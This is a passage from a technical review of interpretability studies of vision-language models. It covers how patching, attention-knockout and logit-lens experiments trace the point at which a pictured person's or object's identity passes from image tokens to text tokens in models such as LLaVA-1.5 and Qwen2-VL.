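To find out whether the image tokens encode the identity before the model reads it, Cohen and colleagues stopped the language model from processing them any further. They chose a source layer s, and set

h(i, ℓ) = h(i, s) for every image position i and every layer ℓ from s to about 20

The query tokens could still attend to the image tokens, but the image tokens' hidden states were the same at each of these layers. If the states are frozen at layer 3 and the model still names Robin Williams, then by layer 3 the image tokens must have held enough information to identify him. They may not have encoded the name itself, since later layers could still have derived it from that information at other token positions.

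When the image's hidden states were frozen from layer 0, before the language model had processed them, LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP still named almost 50 percent of the entities it could normally name, and the version with CLIP named over 30 percent. For these entities, the vision encoder and projector had already supplied the information the model needed. LLaVA-1.5-7B depended more on its language model. It needed 4 to 10 more layers of image processing to reach the same accuracy as the other two, and caught up only when the freeze began at layer 13. It identified more entities with each additional layer of processing.

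The figure for the CLIP version may be too high. Cohen and colleagues ended the freeze at layer 20 because they considered the transfer of the identity mostly complete by then. That is reasonable for LLaVA-1.5-7B and the SigLIP version, but the CLIP version's crossover is at about layer 24. After the freeze ended, several more layers processed its image tokens while the model was still drawing information from them, so some identification could have happened in those layers.

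Freezing can also make the identity seem to appear later than it does. The attention heads at layer 15 were trained on hidden states that had passed through 14 layers, so they may fail to extract an identity that the layer-0 states encode differently. A wrong name after freezing is therefore only weak evidence that the information was missing, though a correct name is good evidence that it was there.

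*ShortV* (2025) measured how much the output changes when the image tokens skip a given layer, using general tasks rather than entity naming. It found that the initial and deep layers contributed less to the image tokens than the middle layers did. The last layer contributes nothing because no later layer uses the result. Cohen and colleagues also found the middle layers important, though in LLaVA-1.5-7B the early layers helped with naming entities too.

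### Does early identification help with facts?

If late identification were the only problem, models should answer factual questions more accurately about entities whose identity is present early. Cohen and colleagues tested this with the two LLaVA-MORE models. They called an entity "early" if the model could still name it with the image states frozen from a layer below 5, and "late" otherwise. The last column below is calculated from their published figures.

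| Model | Entities | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from image | Points lost | Share of text accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with CLIP | Early | 44.2% | 26.0% | 18.2 | 41% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with CLIP | Late | 34.7% | 19.2% | 15.4 | 44% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with SigLIP | Early | 41.7% | 23.4% | 18.3 | 44% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with SigLIP | Late | 33.8% | 16.8% | 17.0 | 50% |

The models were more accurate about entities they recognized early, but this was true for text questions as well as image questions. Cohen and colleagues conclude that knowing an entity well leads to early recognition, not the reverse. Because the drop in percentage points was larger for these entities, they also infer that the models gained nothing from having the identity early.

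The second inference depends on how one measures the drop. If replacing the name with a photograph made a model lose the same fraction of the facts it can recall from text for every entity, the drop in percentage points would be larger for well-known entities. As a share of text accuracy, the drop was smaller for early entities in both models.

The possible benefit is small. If each version had lost the same share on early entities as on late ones, accuracy from images would have been about 24.5 percent instead of 26.0 for the CLIP version, and about 20.7 percent instead of 23.4 for the SigLIP version. Judging by the overall averages, early entities made up roughly a third of the 844 that the CLIP version could name and half of the 660 that the SigLIP version could name. With groups of this size, differences of one to three points could easily be chance. The early entities may also differ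 in other ways, such as by including more logos.

The table shows that having the identity at the image positions early isn't enough, since the models lost more than 40 percent of their text accuracy even for early entities. The freezing experiment is compatible with Cohen and colleagues' suggestion that the identity reaches the query tokens too late, because the model could have named the early entities by reading the frozen states as late as layer 20. But the experiment doesn't establish when the model read them.

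### Unchanged, or no longer read?

Another form of patching seems to suggest that language models hardly need to process image tokens. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to PaliGemma-3B and asked, "How many objects are in the image?" They saved the image states from layers 2 to 4 and pasted them into the last three of the model's 18 layers (15 to 17) in the same run. They then measured how much this changed the next-word probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

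| Model | Divergence after replacing image states | Divergence after replacing text states |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 0.20 | 34.23 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.01 | 11.36 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 0.28 | 40.89 |

Shanbhag and colleagues conclude that image representations undergo little or no transformation in the language model. But they would get the same result if the image states had changed greatly and the last layers no longer used them. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, even a different entity's image states had almost no effect after layer 25 of 32. An earlier version of the same image's states should have even less effect at a similar depth. One could test between the two explanations by pasting in states from a different image at layers 15 to 17. If the answer still didn't change, the model would no longer be using the image positions.

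The comparison with text is also less informative than it appears, because the text positions include the last one, which produces the answer. Overwriting that position's hidden state with one from layer 4 is bound to disrupt the answer, regardless of how much the other text positions change between layers.

Studies of how the image states change suggest that both explanations are partly true, at different depths. Through the middle layers, image states stay fairly close to their starting point. *LatentLens* (2026) reports that their cosine similarity to the input is often above 0.8 in these layers, where 1 would mean no change in direction. Even at a similarity of 0.8, the part of the vector at right angles to the original direction has 60 percent of the vector's length, and an identity could be encoded there. Shanbhag and colleagues found a larger divergence, 0.89, when they pasted early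 image states into PaliGemma-3B's middle layers.

In the late layers, image states change a lot, but the model makes little use of the changes. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Attend, Transform, or Silence*, measured the size of each layer's update to the image tokens and estimated its influence on the hidden state at the last position of the prompt. In LLaVA-1.5, the updates grew sharply after layer 24 while their influence continued to fall. Freezing the image states from that layer on lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score by at most one point on any of four general benchmarks, and Qwen3-VL-8B's by at most 0.3. So when patching the image states in a late layer has no effect, that is poor evidence that the states haven't changed.

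*Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal, 2026) tested more combinations of layers by pasting image states from earlier layers into later ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions kept almost the same meaning even when the two layers were far apart, and LLaVA-1.5-7B showed a similar pattern. This seems to conflict with the freezing experiment, in which LLaVA-1.5-7B needed many layers of image processing to name entities. The tasks probably explain the difference. Counting objects doesn't require identifying a particular entity, and a caption such as "a man speaking into a microphone" can keep its meaning even if the model can no longer identify the man, so measuring how similar captions are could miss that loss.

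### Image positions, query positions or both

Replacing only the image states shows how much the answer depends on them, but not how much the other positions contribute. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of replacing states at image and text positions, using pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. At one layer, they replaced either all the hidden states, only those at the image positions or only those at the text positions with states from a run on an ordinary yellow banana. They then counted how often the answer changed from "blue" to "yellow". They used 100 pictures for each model.

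| Model | Changed answers, all positions | Changed answers, image only | Changed answers, text only | Effect kept with image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78 | 77 | 1 | 99% |
| LLaVA-Next | 60 | 58 | 0 | 97% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 68 | 67 | 0 | 99% |
| DeepSeek-Janus | 82 | 83 | 0 | 101% |
| InternVL2 | 63 | 51 | 1 | 81% |
| Qwen2-VL | 82 | 57 | 0 | 70% |

Replacing the image states alone had essentially the full effect in the LLaVA models and DeepSeek-Janus, as well as in larger versions of LLaVA-1.5, InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suggest that the smaller Qwen2-VL had moved some of the visual information into the text positions.

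That is a plausible reading of the 70 percent, though the models aren't quite comparable. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues chose the layer for each model according to when the logit lens began to rank the pictured colour above the usual one. They patched LLaVA-1.5-7B at layer 12 of 32, where Cohen and colleagues also found that the image positions still determined the answer. They patched Qwen2-VL at layer 18 of 28, and by that depth more information could have left the image positions in any model. But depth can't be the only reason, because in LLaVA-OneVision, which also has 28 layers, the pictured colour overtook the usual one at around layer 17 on average, and replacing the image states alone kept 99 percent of the effect.

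Qwen2-VL's results also show that patching one group of positions at a time can miss relevant information. Replacing the text states alone changed none of its answers, but about 25 answers changed only when both the text and image states were replaced. In those cases, "blue" was probably encoded in both places, and either copy was enough to preserve the answer. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows mathematically, for simplified networks, that patching single sites can miss effects that depend on several sites together.

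Nooralahzadeh and colleagues mainly studied why models sometimes answer "yellow" for a blue banana. They compared each model's hidden states for the altered and ordinary pictures. The difference between them was about as large when the model answered "yellow" as when it answered "blue", with ratios between 0.81 and 1.20 across ten models. The hidden states therefore encoded the colour even when the model answered wrongly. But colour is a visible property that many image patches share, and a person's identity may be harder to encode and may move through the network differently.

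Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, came closer to identity by asking about objects, with questions such as "What is the person holding?" They took pairs of images with different answers, y and ỹ, and patched states from the second image's run into the first. They scored each patch by how much of the second answer's probability it produced:

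score = [P(ỹ, patched) − P(ỹ, first image)] / [P(ỹ, second image) − P(ỹ, first image)]

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it made the second answer as likely as the second image did. In Qwen3-VL-4B, replacing the image states had a strong effect on object recognition, while replacing the query states had no effect at any layer. Even when Salazar and colleagues replaced the query states at all layers at once, the answer followed the image states in 96.7 percent of 61 pairs of natural photographs. LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL3.5-4B also showed no sign of using the query states for this task. The last position seems to read the object directly from the image tokens.

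If models name people and landmarks in the same way, the crossover in Cohen and colleagues' experiment marks the point by which the name has reached the last position, and gives little evidence of when it reaches the query tokens. Questions about facts may work differently. For questions about where one object is relative to another, Qwen3-VL-4B's answer followed the query states in 91.4 percent of natural photographs. Even for object recognition, the query states began to affect the answer when the prompt listed the possible answers. Asking for a pictured person's spouse also requires the model to combine what it sees with other information, but Salazar and colleagues didn't test such questions.

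The query tokens can hold enough information to identify an object even when the model relies on the image tokens. Salazar and colleagues replaced the photograph with random noise and patched in the query states from the run with the real photograph. Qwen3-VL-4B still identified the object in 81.9 percent of cases, choosing from a fixed list of 22. The model hadn't relied on this information in the query tokens while the image tokens were intact.

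## Blocking the query tokens' access to the image

Attention knockout prevents chosen text positions from attending to the image positions in chosen layers. Unlike activation patching, it doesn't change the hidden states at the image positions. It stops information from passing directly from the photograph to those text positions in those layers. If the model still names Robin Williams, it can do so without that direct transfer.

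### How a knockout works

For every position i, an attention head computes a vector q_i, and for every position j it computes two more, k_j and v_j. (Every position has a q vector, including the image positions, so the q has nothing to do with query tokens.) The head scores each pair of positions by comparing q_i with k_j. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, add a second mask to the usual one:

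weight(i, j) = softmax over j of [ q_i · k_j / √d + M(i, j) + M_ko(i, j) ]

Here d is the length of the vectors, and M is the causal mask, which hides later positions. The knockout mask M_ko is minus infinity when i is a blocked text position and j is an image position, and 0 otherwise. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so a score of minus infinity becomes a weight of exactly zero. The head then adds up the vectors v_j, each multiplied by its weight.

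Suppose the word "subject" can attend to two image tokens, the word "the" and itself, with these scores:

| Position attended to | Score | Weight before | Weight after knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image token on the face | 3 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Image token on the background | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| "the" | 0 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| "subject" | 1 | 0.11 | 0.73 |

The knockout removes the image tokens as intended, but it also makes the weight on the two words nearly seven times as large, because the weights must still sum to one. The head therefore produces a vector unlike those that later layers normally receive, which may cause some of the damage to the answer.

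A knockout in some layers also leaves other routes open. Information that reached "subject" in an earlier layer stays in that token's hidden state, and the last position can still read the image directly unless the experimenter blocks it too. A large drop in accuracy shows that the model needed the blocked connection, but accuracy may drop only slightly if another connection carried the same information.

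### The layers that carry a name

Cohen and colleagues used knockouts to study how LLaVA-1.5-7B names individuals. They asked the model to identify the subject of an image, and blocked both the prompt's text tokens and the generated tokens from attending to the image. In one version they blocked attention from a chosen layer to the top of the network, and in the other from the first layer up to a chosen layer.

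Naming failed completely when the block covered at least the top half of the network, but was almost unaffected when it covered only the last third. The sharp change came between layers 15 and 20, consistent with the crossover at about layer 20 in the patching experiment. By about that depth, the text positions already hold the image information needed for naming.

With each additional layer blocked from the bottom up, the model named fewer entities, and the losses grew faster around the middle layers until naming collapsed. Even so, the model could still name most entities when its query tokens started attending to the image only in quite late layers.

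In answers about photographs of LeBron James and Donald Trump, the model lost the name before the category, so a test that scores categories could miss the loss of a name. With the first ten layers blocked, the model still named James and called him a professional basketball player, though it got his birth year wrong. When the block reached layer 19, it described a man holding a basketball who appeared to be a player, and with one more layer blocked, it no longer mentioned the basketball. The correct name returned briefly at layer 22, but by layer 29 the model called him "Mike". The model still named Trump with the first four layers blocked, but with five blocked it described only a man in a suit who might be a public speaker or a politician.

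The patching results make it less likely that the early layers carry part of the identity to the text. When the photograph was switched at layer 14, the model still named the new entity every time. Blocking the first 13 layers leaves the same later layers open, yet the model then fails to name some entities. The early layers may therefore supply something that any photograph would, such as a signal that an image is present. Or the distorted weights may leave the text positions less able to take in information from the image in later layers.

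Cohen and colleagues blocked all the text positions together, so their experiment shows when the identity leaves the image, but not whether it goes to the word "subject", to the end of the prompt, or to both.

### A description held in the query tokens

Kaduri and colleagues separated these destinations, though mostly for object categories. They gave InternVL2-76B, a large open model, 80 everyday photographs with the instruction "describe the image". They then had GPT-4 list the objects in the normal description and in the one produced under a knockout, and measured the overlap as an F1 score, where 1 is perfect agreement. Because GPT-4's matching is noisy, even a harmless knockout scored only about 0.8.

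In the first experiment, the generated tokens couldn't attend to the image in any layer, so the model had to write its description from the information already in the query tokens. It scored 0.4. It still described a black cat sitting in a sink, but left out the faucet and the toothpaste. For a photograph of a marine, it mentioned the person and the sunglasses, omitted the smartphone and described a white cap as black. The query tokens evidently hold a compressed description of the picture, with the main objects and few details.

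The second experiment did the reverse, letting the generated tokens attend to the image but not the query tokens, and the score fell to zero. Kaduri and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model depends on the compressed description, but at least part of the result has a simpler explanation. The model produces its first word at the last position of the prompt, which was also blocked from the image. With no sign of an image there, the output began with an apology for not being able to see one, and the later words continued the apology. The result shows that the prompt needs some access to the image, but it's weak evidence about how much of the description has to pass through the prompt.

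Kaduri and colleagues also tested recognition of individuals, in an experiment they designed to save computation. They ran the model on an image with the instruction "describe the image", kept the hidden states of the query tokens and threw away the image tokens. They then asked yes/no questions from MME, a benchmark where random guessing scores 50 percent. In other versions, they kept the 2 percent of image tokens that received the most attention, either alone or together with the query tokens.

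| Questions about | Full image | Query tokens only | 2% of image tokens only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 83.2% | 70.0% | 52.1% | 77.9% |
| Artworks | 86.9% | 72.5% | 78.0% | 83.5% |
| Landmarks | 90.4% | 64.9% | 68.4% | 71.9% |
| Number of objects | 81.7% | 46.7% | 56.7% | 78.3% |
| Colours | 86.7% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 70.0% |

When the model could use only the query tokens, it did no better than guessing on counts and colours but kept much of its accuracy on celebrities and artworks. The instruction hadn't asked who was pictured, and the query tokens couldn't attend to the later questions, so some information about the individual reaches the query tokens without being requested. The query tokens also held more of this information than the model's written descriptions. GPT-4 answered only 36 percent of the celebrity questions correctly from those descriptions, because they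 often omit the name.

These figures probably overstate how much identity information the query tokens hold, because yes/no questions are as lenient here as in Vo and colleagues' recognition test. Still, the result is the most direct evidence from knockouts and related methods that the entity's identity, and not only its category, reaches the query tokens.

### Early, middle or both

Knockout studies differ on when the transfer happens. Kaduri and colleagues found that when they allowed InternVL2-76B to attend to the image only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the network, its descriptions scored between 0.75 and 0.81, close to the ceiling. Blocking attention to the image from layer 40 upward also made little difference. The often-quoted figure of a quarter applies to this large model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the layers that mattered were 4 to 20, about half of the network. Cohen and colleagues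 also found that the model had finished extracting names from the image by layer 20.

*Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) places the start much lower. It studies LLaVA-1.5-13B on GQA, a benchmark of questions about the objects in photographs and their attributes, so it too tests categories. Its knockouts cover a few neighbouring layers at a time, and the drop in the answer's probability shows what those layers carry. The results suggest three stages:

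1. In layers 0 to 4, the question's tokens take in general information about the whole image.
2. Around layer 10, they take in information about the particular objects that the question mentions.
3. In higher layers, the last position takes the combined result from the question's tokens.

*Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) likewise reports that most visual information enters the instruction tokens in shallow layers.

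Much of the conflict disappears because the two kinds of experiment measure different things. Blocking a short window of layers measures what those layers contribute in a normal run, and it can lower the answer's probability without changing the answer. Kaduri and colleagues instead left only the middle layers unblocked to test whether they were enough. Both results hold if the early layers normally pass on visual information that the middle layers can also supply when the early layers are blocked.

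The second stage occurs a quarter of the way up a 40-layer model, whereas the information needed to name an entity leaves the image tokens later, between layers 15 and 20 of 32. Models may distinguish categories, such as dogs and tables, in earlier layers than they distinguish individual people. The two experiments may also measure different transfers of information. The question's tokens may receive visual information by layer 10 while the end of the prompt continues to read the image until layer 20, and Cohen and colleagues' block would detect only the later transfer. A knockout experiment comparing categories and individuals in the same model with the same prompt would separate these explanations, but none has been done yet.

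### Why no single attention head explains much

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each layer, that could carry information from the image to the text. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, tried to find the heads that matter for this transfer. They asked ten models from the LLaVA, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2-VL families to name the category of the main object in an image in a single word, such as "dog".

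Their method replaces the image's k and v vectors in a head with averages from 100 other photographs, instead of setting scores to minus infinity. This avoids the distortion in the numerical example above. The head still attends to image-like vectors, but they contain no information about this particular image.

Removing one head at a time revealed little. In 80 percent of cases, no single head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5 percent of the change in the right word's score. Other heads could apparently make up for the missing one. So Kim and colleagues removed a random three-quarters of the heads, recorded the score and repeated this 10,000 times for each image. They then fitted a linear regression:

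π̂(x) = θ · x + b

The vector x has one entry per head, 1 if the head is intact and 0 if it is removed. The score π(x) is the right word's score before the softmax, scaled to equal 0 with every head removed and 1 with none removed. Each entry of θ estimates how much keeping one head raises this scaled score, whichever other heads are present.

The formula ignores all interaction between heads, yet it predicted the scores well. On held-out runs, it explained 82 percent of the variance for LLaVA-1.5-7B and between 77 and 92 percent across the ten models. However, the estimates depend on the set-up. Because three-quarters of the heads are gone in every run, θ measures what a head contributes when few others can replace it, which is more than it contributes in the intact model.

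Kim and colleagues then restored heads in order of importance, and a fairly small set recovered 80 percent of the score. Removing that same set from the intact model lowered the score by much less, so they had to remove many more heads to bring it below 20 percent. The models evidently have spare routes from image to text, and the larger models had more of them. This redundancy matters for every knockout in this section, because a model that loses one route may use another.

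The important heads were mostly in the middle and later layers. Some contributed for nearly every image, others only for certain kinds of object. The model relied on similar heads for images of the same kind of object, even when the object's size and position differed, and this pattern also held for sketches and clip art. Rewording the prompt changed little.

Kim and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the output of the top heads. For a photograph of a dog, several heads favoured "dog". For a doughnut, they favoured words such as "bread" and "cookie". Each head seems to carry something close to a word, which suggests that the image tokens already hold a partly verbal description. But the doughnut example shows that a head's contribution can be approximate. A related word like "bread" helps when the task is to name a category, but "actor" would help much less in identifying which actor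 is in the picture.

### Through the question or straight to the end

Kim and colleagues then tested which text tokens the important heads write to. Their prompt had about 20 tokens after the image: the question, the request for a single word, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn and ends in a colon. They blocked one text token at a time from accessing the image, and only the marker and the final colon mattered. LLaVA-1.5-7B retained 97.7 percent of its score when only three of the tokens after the image kept their access. Across the ten models, this figure ranged from 82 to 99 percent.

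The model did not need the query tokens to receive anything from the image. Kim and colleagues infer that the meaning of the question first moves to the end of the prompt, where attention heads then retrieve from the image what the question asks for. This seems to directly contradict the idea that the entity's identity passes through the query tokens.

This result depends partly on how Kaduri and colleagues define query tokens: they count everything between the image and the answer, including the last position. In their test with yes/no questions, they stored 60 query tokens, far more than "describe the image" contains, so the 60 probably include the markers around the instruction. Their compressed description could therefore be largely in the closing tokens that Kim and colleagues identified.

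The rest seems to depend on the task. A one-word answer comes from the last position, and the question "What is the main object in the image?" contains no word that the model could usefully match to part of the picture, though other prompts do. In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave two models short videos, each with two descriptions in Italian, one correct and one slightly wrong, and asked for the correct one. In one pair, a girl is upset because of a cockroach in the correct description and because of a loud noise in the wrong one. They then blocked access to the video from parts of the prompt in every layer.

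Cutting off the first description from the video changed 15 to 25 percent of the answers, depending on the model and the kind of question, and cutting off the second changed 11 to 18 percent. Cutting off the instruction to choose changed only 5 to 9 percent, and cutting off the response changed 3 to 8 percent. For questions about causes, Qwen2.5-VL was right 81 percent of the time with full access to the video and 62 percent with no video. When the response could attend to the video but none of the user's text could, accuracy fell by 15.5 points, most of the way to the level without video.

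Testa and colleagues found that nouns were consistently among the words in the descriptions for which access to the image mattered most, while verbs mattered more for questions about the order of events. Sentences usually contain more nouns than verbs, so part of the difference may come from cutting more connections when nouns are blocked. Still, a noun such as "cockroach" gives the model something to check against the picture, unlike the instruction "choose the correct description".

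*From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) found the same indirect route in models that take in both sound and video, using multiple-choice questions about who speaks in a video and when. Blocking the last token's access to the video and audio had no clear effect in any layer. Blocking the question's access to the video and audio in the middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer, as did blocking the last token's access to the question in later layers. The options in these questions describe people ("the man with glasses") but never name them.

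| Study | What the model had to do | Individuals or categories | Text positions that received the image information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Name the subject | Individuals | Prompt and generated text, blocked together |
| Kaduri and colleagues, knockouts | Describe the image | Categories | Prompt, including its end, and generated text |
| Kaduri and colleagues, stored tokens | Answer yes/no questions | Both | Prompt, including its end |
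| *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* | Answer questions about objects | Categories and attributes | Question |
| Kim and colleagues | Name the main object in one word | Categories | End of the prompt |
| Testa and colleagues | Choose between two descriptions | Objects and events | Descriptions, especially nouns |
| Suharitdamrong and colleagues | Choose among four options | People described, not named | Question with its options |

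The pattern fits Salazar and colleagues' patching results, in which the query tokens had no effect on plain object recognition but did have one when the prompt listed the possible answers. Visual information goes to words in the prompt that the model can match with the picture. If there are none, it goes directly from the image to the end of the prompt.

On this account, when a prompt asks for the name of the person in a photograph, the name should go straight to the end of the prompt, as in Kim and colleagues' task. A request for the person's spouse is harder to predict. Because "the subject of this image" refers to something in the picture, the identity could go to the word "subject" first, where the MLPs could enrich it as they enrich a written name. But "subject" fits any photograph, so it is a much poorer match than "cockroach". If the identity goes only to the end of the prompt, and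 only in layers 15 to 20, the MLPs in the first half of the network never process a text position that contains it.

An experiment could test this by asking for the pictured person's spouse while blocking access to the image for the question's words but not for the end of the prompt. A large drop in accuracy would show that the identity has to pass through the question's words.

### Heads that models share

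Kim and colleagues noticed that LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, which they describe as sharing a language model, also have their important heads in similar places. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, tested this kind of overlap directly. They gave eleven models a phrase describing an object in an image and asked for the coordinates of a box around it. They ranked the heads by how strongly the output tokens attended, through each head, to the image tokens inside the correct box, and masked the top 20, roughly 2 percent of the total.

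In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, masking the 20 heads lowered accuracy to about 7 percent, compared with 86 percent when 20 random heads were masked. The model still wrote the coordinates in the right format but put the box in the wrong place. Masking the same 20 heads also reduced accuracy on other tasks. On questions about objects' attributes, accuracy fell from 63.8 to 40.5 percent, while masking random heads lowered it by 0.1 points.

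Park and colleagues then found the top heads in one model and masked the heads at the same places in another. Magma-8B and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B both build on Llama 3 but have different vision encoders, projectors and training. When each was masked at the places of the other's top heads, Magma fell from 68.8 percent to zero and LLaVA-NeXT from 85.8 to 5.8 percent. Two other pairs of models that share a language model also showed large drops.

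The most likely explanation is that these heads already fetched information from earlier text before the language model received any images, and that multimodal training led the model to use them on image tokens too. If so, the depth at which an adapter model reads an image may depend largely on which layers of its language model had developed such heads. But Park and colleagues' evidence is about finding an object that the prompt describes. Locating a man in a photograph is easier than identifying him, and a model could use different heads to carry his identity.

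Masking 20 heads can be decisive even though Kim and colleagues found that single heads hardly matter, because masking 20 at once also removes many of the heads that would have compensated for one another. There may also be fewer substitutes when the task is to point to a precise location than when it is to name a dog, since many parts of the picture can help identify the dog.

### Attention weight and the flow of information

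Attention weights are easy to record and seem to show where information goes. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the share of the last token's attention that goes to the video is low through most of the network, but it jumps at layer 31 and stays high to the end. The simplest interpretation is that the model takes information from the video one last time before it answers.

Suharitdamrong and colleagues tested this by blocking attention to the video from layer 31 through the final layer. Without a block, the model answered 42.24 percent of the four-option questions correctly, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy was still 42.24 percent when the last token was blocked from the video. It was 42.31 percent when all the text was blocked from the video, and 42.52 percent when all the text was blocked from both video and audio. The answers therefore did not depend on attention to the video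 or audio in these late layers.

Most of this attention went to a few tokens, generally the first one in a video frame. These tokens had unusually long hidden-state vectors, with extreme values in the same few dimensions as certain system-prompt tokens that also attract attention. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. They can arise because a head's attention weights must sum to one even when no position holds anything useful. The head passes on each weight multiplied by the vector v_j, so even a weight of 0.8 adds nothing about the picture if that token's v_j contains nothing about it.

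Kim and colleagues found a similar mismatch in images. A head's total attention to the image tokens did not correlate significantly with its importance in the regression. In the LLaVA models, heads in the early layers attended strongly to the image but contributed little. Because strong attention doesn't always mean a large contribution, attention alone can't show that the query tokens hold a compressed description of the image. Kaduri and colleagues observed that these tokens attract over 60 percent of the generated tokens' attention while making up less than 5 percent of the sequence, but that figure could have reflected attention sinks. The evidence for a compressed description is that the model can describe the picture when the query tokens are its only source of information about it.

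Attention weights are more useful when they measure attention to the relevant part of the image. Park and colleagues ranked heads by their attention weight on the object in question, confirmed each ranking by masking, and found some of the most influential heads yet identified. Kim and colleagues also estimated the importance of individual image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which had a correlation of 0.70 with attention weight. Only some of the tokens on the main object contributed to the answer. A few background tokens also contributed, possibly because the vision encoder stores information about the whole image in them. If the same is true for images of people, patching or blocking only the tokens that cover a face will miss part of what the model uses to identify the person.

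## Decoding the entity from hidden states

In a decoding experiment, an experimenter records the hidden state at some position and layer and tries to identify the pictured entity from it, either by comparing the state with the model's representations of words or by training a classifier on it. Patching and knockout experiments change the model's run and measure the effect on its answer, whereas decoding leaves the run unchanged. Decoding can reveal the entity's identity in places where an intervention has no visible effect, but it can't show that the model uses that information.

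### What the vision encoder supplies

Evidence that CLIP represents individual people is older than the LLaVA models that use it. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) looked for the images that most strongly activate single neurons in CLIP, and found neurons for famous people and fictional characters. The Spider-Man neuron responds to photographs of someone in the costume, comic-book drawings of the character and images of the written word "spider".

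Such a neuron identifies an entity only roughly. The Spider-Man neuron also responds to photographs of spiders. Goh and colleagues found no neuron for the actor Jennifer Aniston, although a neuron for the television series *Friends* responds to her. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the same research, reports that CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, although the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They suspect that the network encodes the city as a direction across many neurons, or in some more complex way. Decoding whole hidden states, as later studies mostly do, can pick up information that no single neuron carries.

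These neurons don't show that LLaVA's image tokens identify people. They come from a convolutional version of CLIP, whereas LLaVA uses a transformer version and passes on a separate vector for each patch rather than one summary of the whole image. The freezing experiment is better evidence because LLaVA-MORE with CLIP could name some entities from image tokens that its language model had not processed.

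Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Images Like Texts*, tried to trace recognition through the encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They removed every encoder layer above a chosen one, passed that layer's output through the projector and the language model, and read off a word for each patch. In 50 photographs, attribute words such as "fur" and "yellow" became more common from encoder layer 5 and peaked around layer 15 of 24. Object names such as "bear" then replaced them.

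That order is plausible, but each reading also includes 25 layers of processing by the language model, so some of the recognition may have happened there. The projector was also trained on the encoder's full output, so a vector from encoder layer 5 differs from the inputs it was trained on. Li and colleagues argue that the projector can still handle it, because each layer only adds to what earlier layers produced. They studied objects and attributes, so their results don't show when the encoder begins to distinguish one person from another.

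### Which image tokens hold an object

It helps to know which image tokens matter before decoding them. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) used photographs in which one object covered about 2 to 4 percent of the area. They kept only photographs where LLaVA-1.5 normally identified the object but missed it when the object was covered with noise. They then replaced selected image tokens with an average token and asked the model for a description.

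Replacing the tokens on the object and those next to them, 33 on average, removed the object from the description in 72 percent of cases. Replacing 40 random tokens did so in only 2 percent. A few background tokens have unusually long vectors, and some researchers think these store information about the whole image. Replacing them removed the object in 5 percent of cases.

Most of the information is therefore in the tokens at the object's location. In the remaining 28 percent of cases, the model still mentioned the object, though it had missed it when noise covered it. Some information must therefore have spread to tokens farther away, probably inside the vision encoder.

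### The logit lens and its bias towards late layers

The logit lens multiplies the hidden state at position i and layer ℓ by the matrix of the model's output layer, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

p(i, ℓ) = softmax(W_U · h(i, ℓ))

The experimenter then checks which tokens get the highest probability.

Neo and colleagues applied it to the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5 with 170 photographs of large objects. For each photograph, they found the layer where the largest share of the object's tokens had its name as their top word. This was layer 25.7 of 33 on average, counting the input, and 23.7 percent of the object's tokens gave the right name there. Some top words were more specific than the name, such as "diam", the beginning of "diamond", for the pattern on a sweater. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the best layer averaged 25.1 of 29, and only 6.5 percent of the tokens gave the right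 name there, although a few already did so in early layers.

The results suggest that image tokens come to encode objects late, but the logit lens favours late layers because W_U was trained to decode hidden states from the end of the network. A hidden state at layer 5 might encode "dog" in a form that W_U can't decode until later layers convert it, and the logit lens would miss it. A low score in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

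The output layer also predicts the next token, which may not be what a position encodes. *LatentLens* gives the example of a picture that contains the written word "couch". At the word's position, the logit lens returned "es" and "potato", which are reasonable continuations of "couch" but don't describe the picture.

The logit lens is also poorly suited to identifying individuals, because the vocabulary consists of words and word fragments and has no token for a person such as Robin Williams. At one position, the lens could show at most "Robin" or "Williams", and both names fit many other people.

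The late peak also can't mark the point where the identity becomes usable, because LLaVA-1.5-7B still named the original entity when Cohen and colleagues switched the photograph after layer 25. Object names are thus easiest to decode from the image tokens at about the depth where the model has stopped relying on those tokens.

### Other evidence for late alignment

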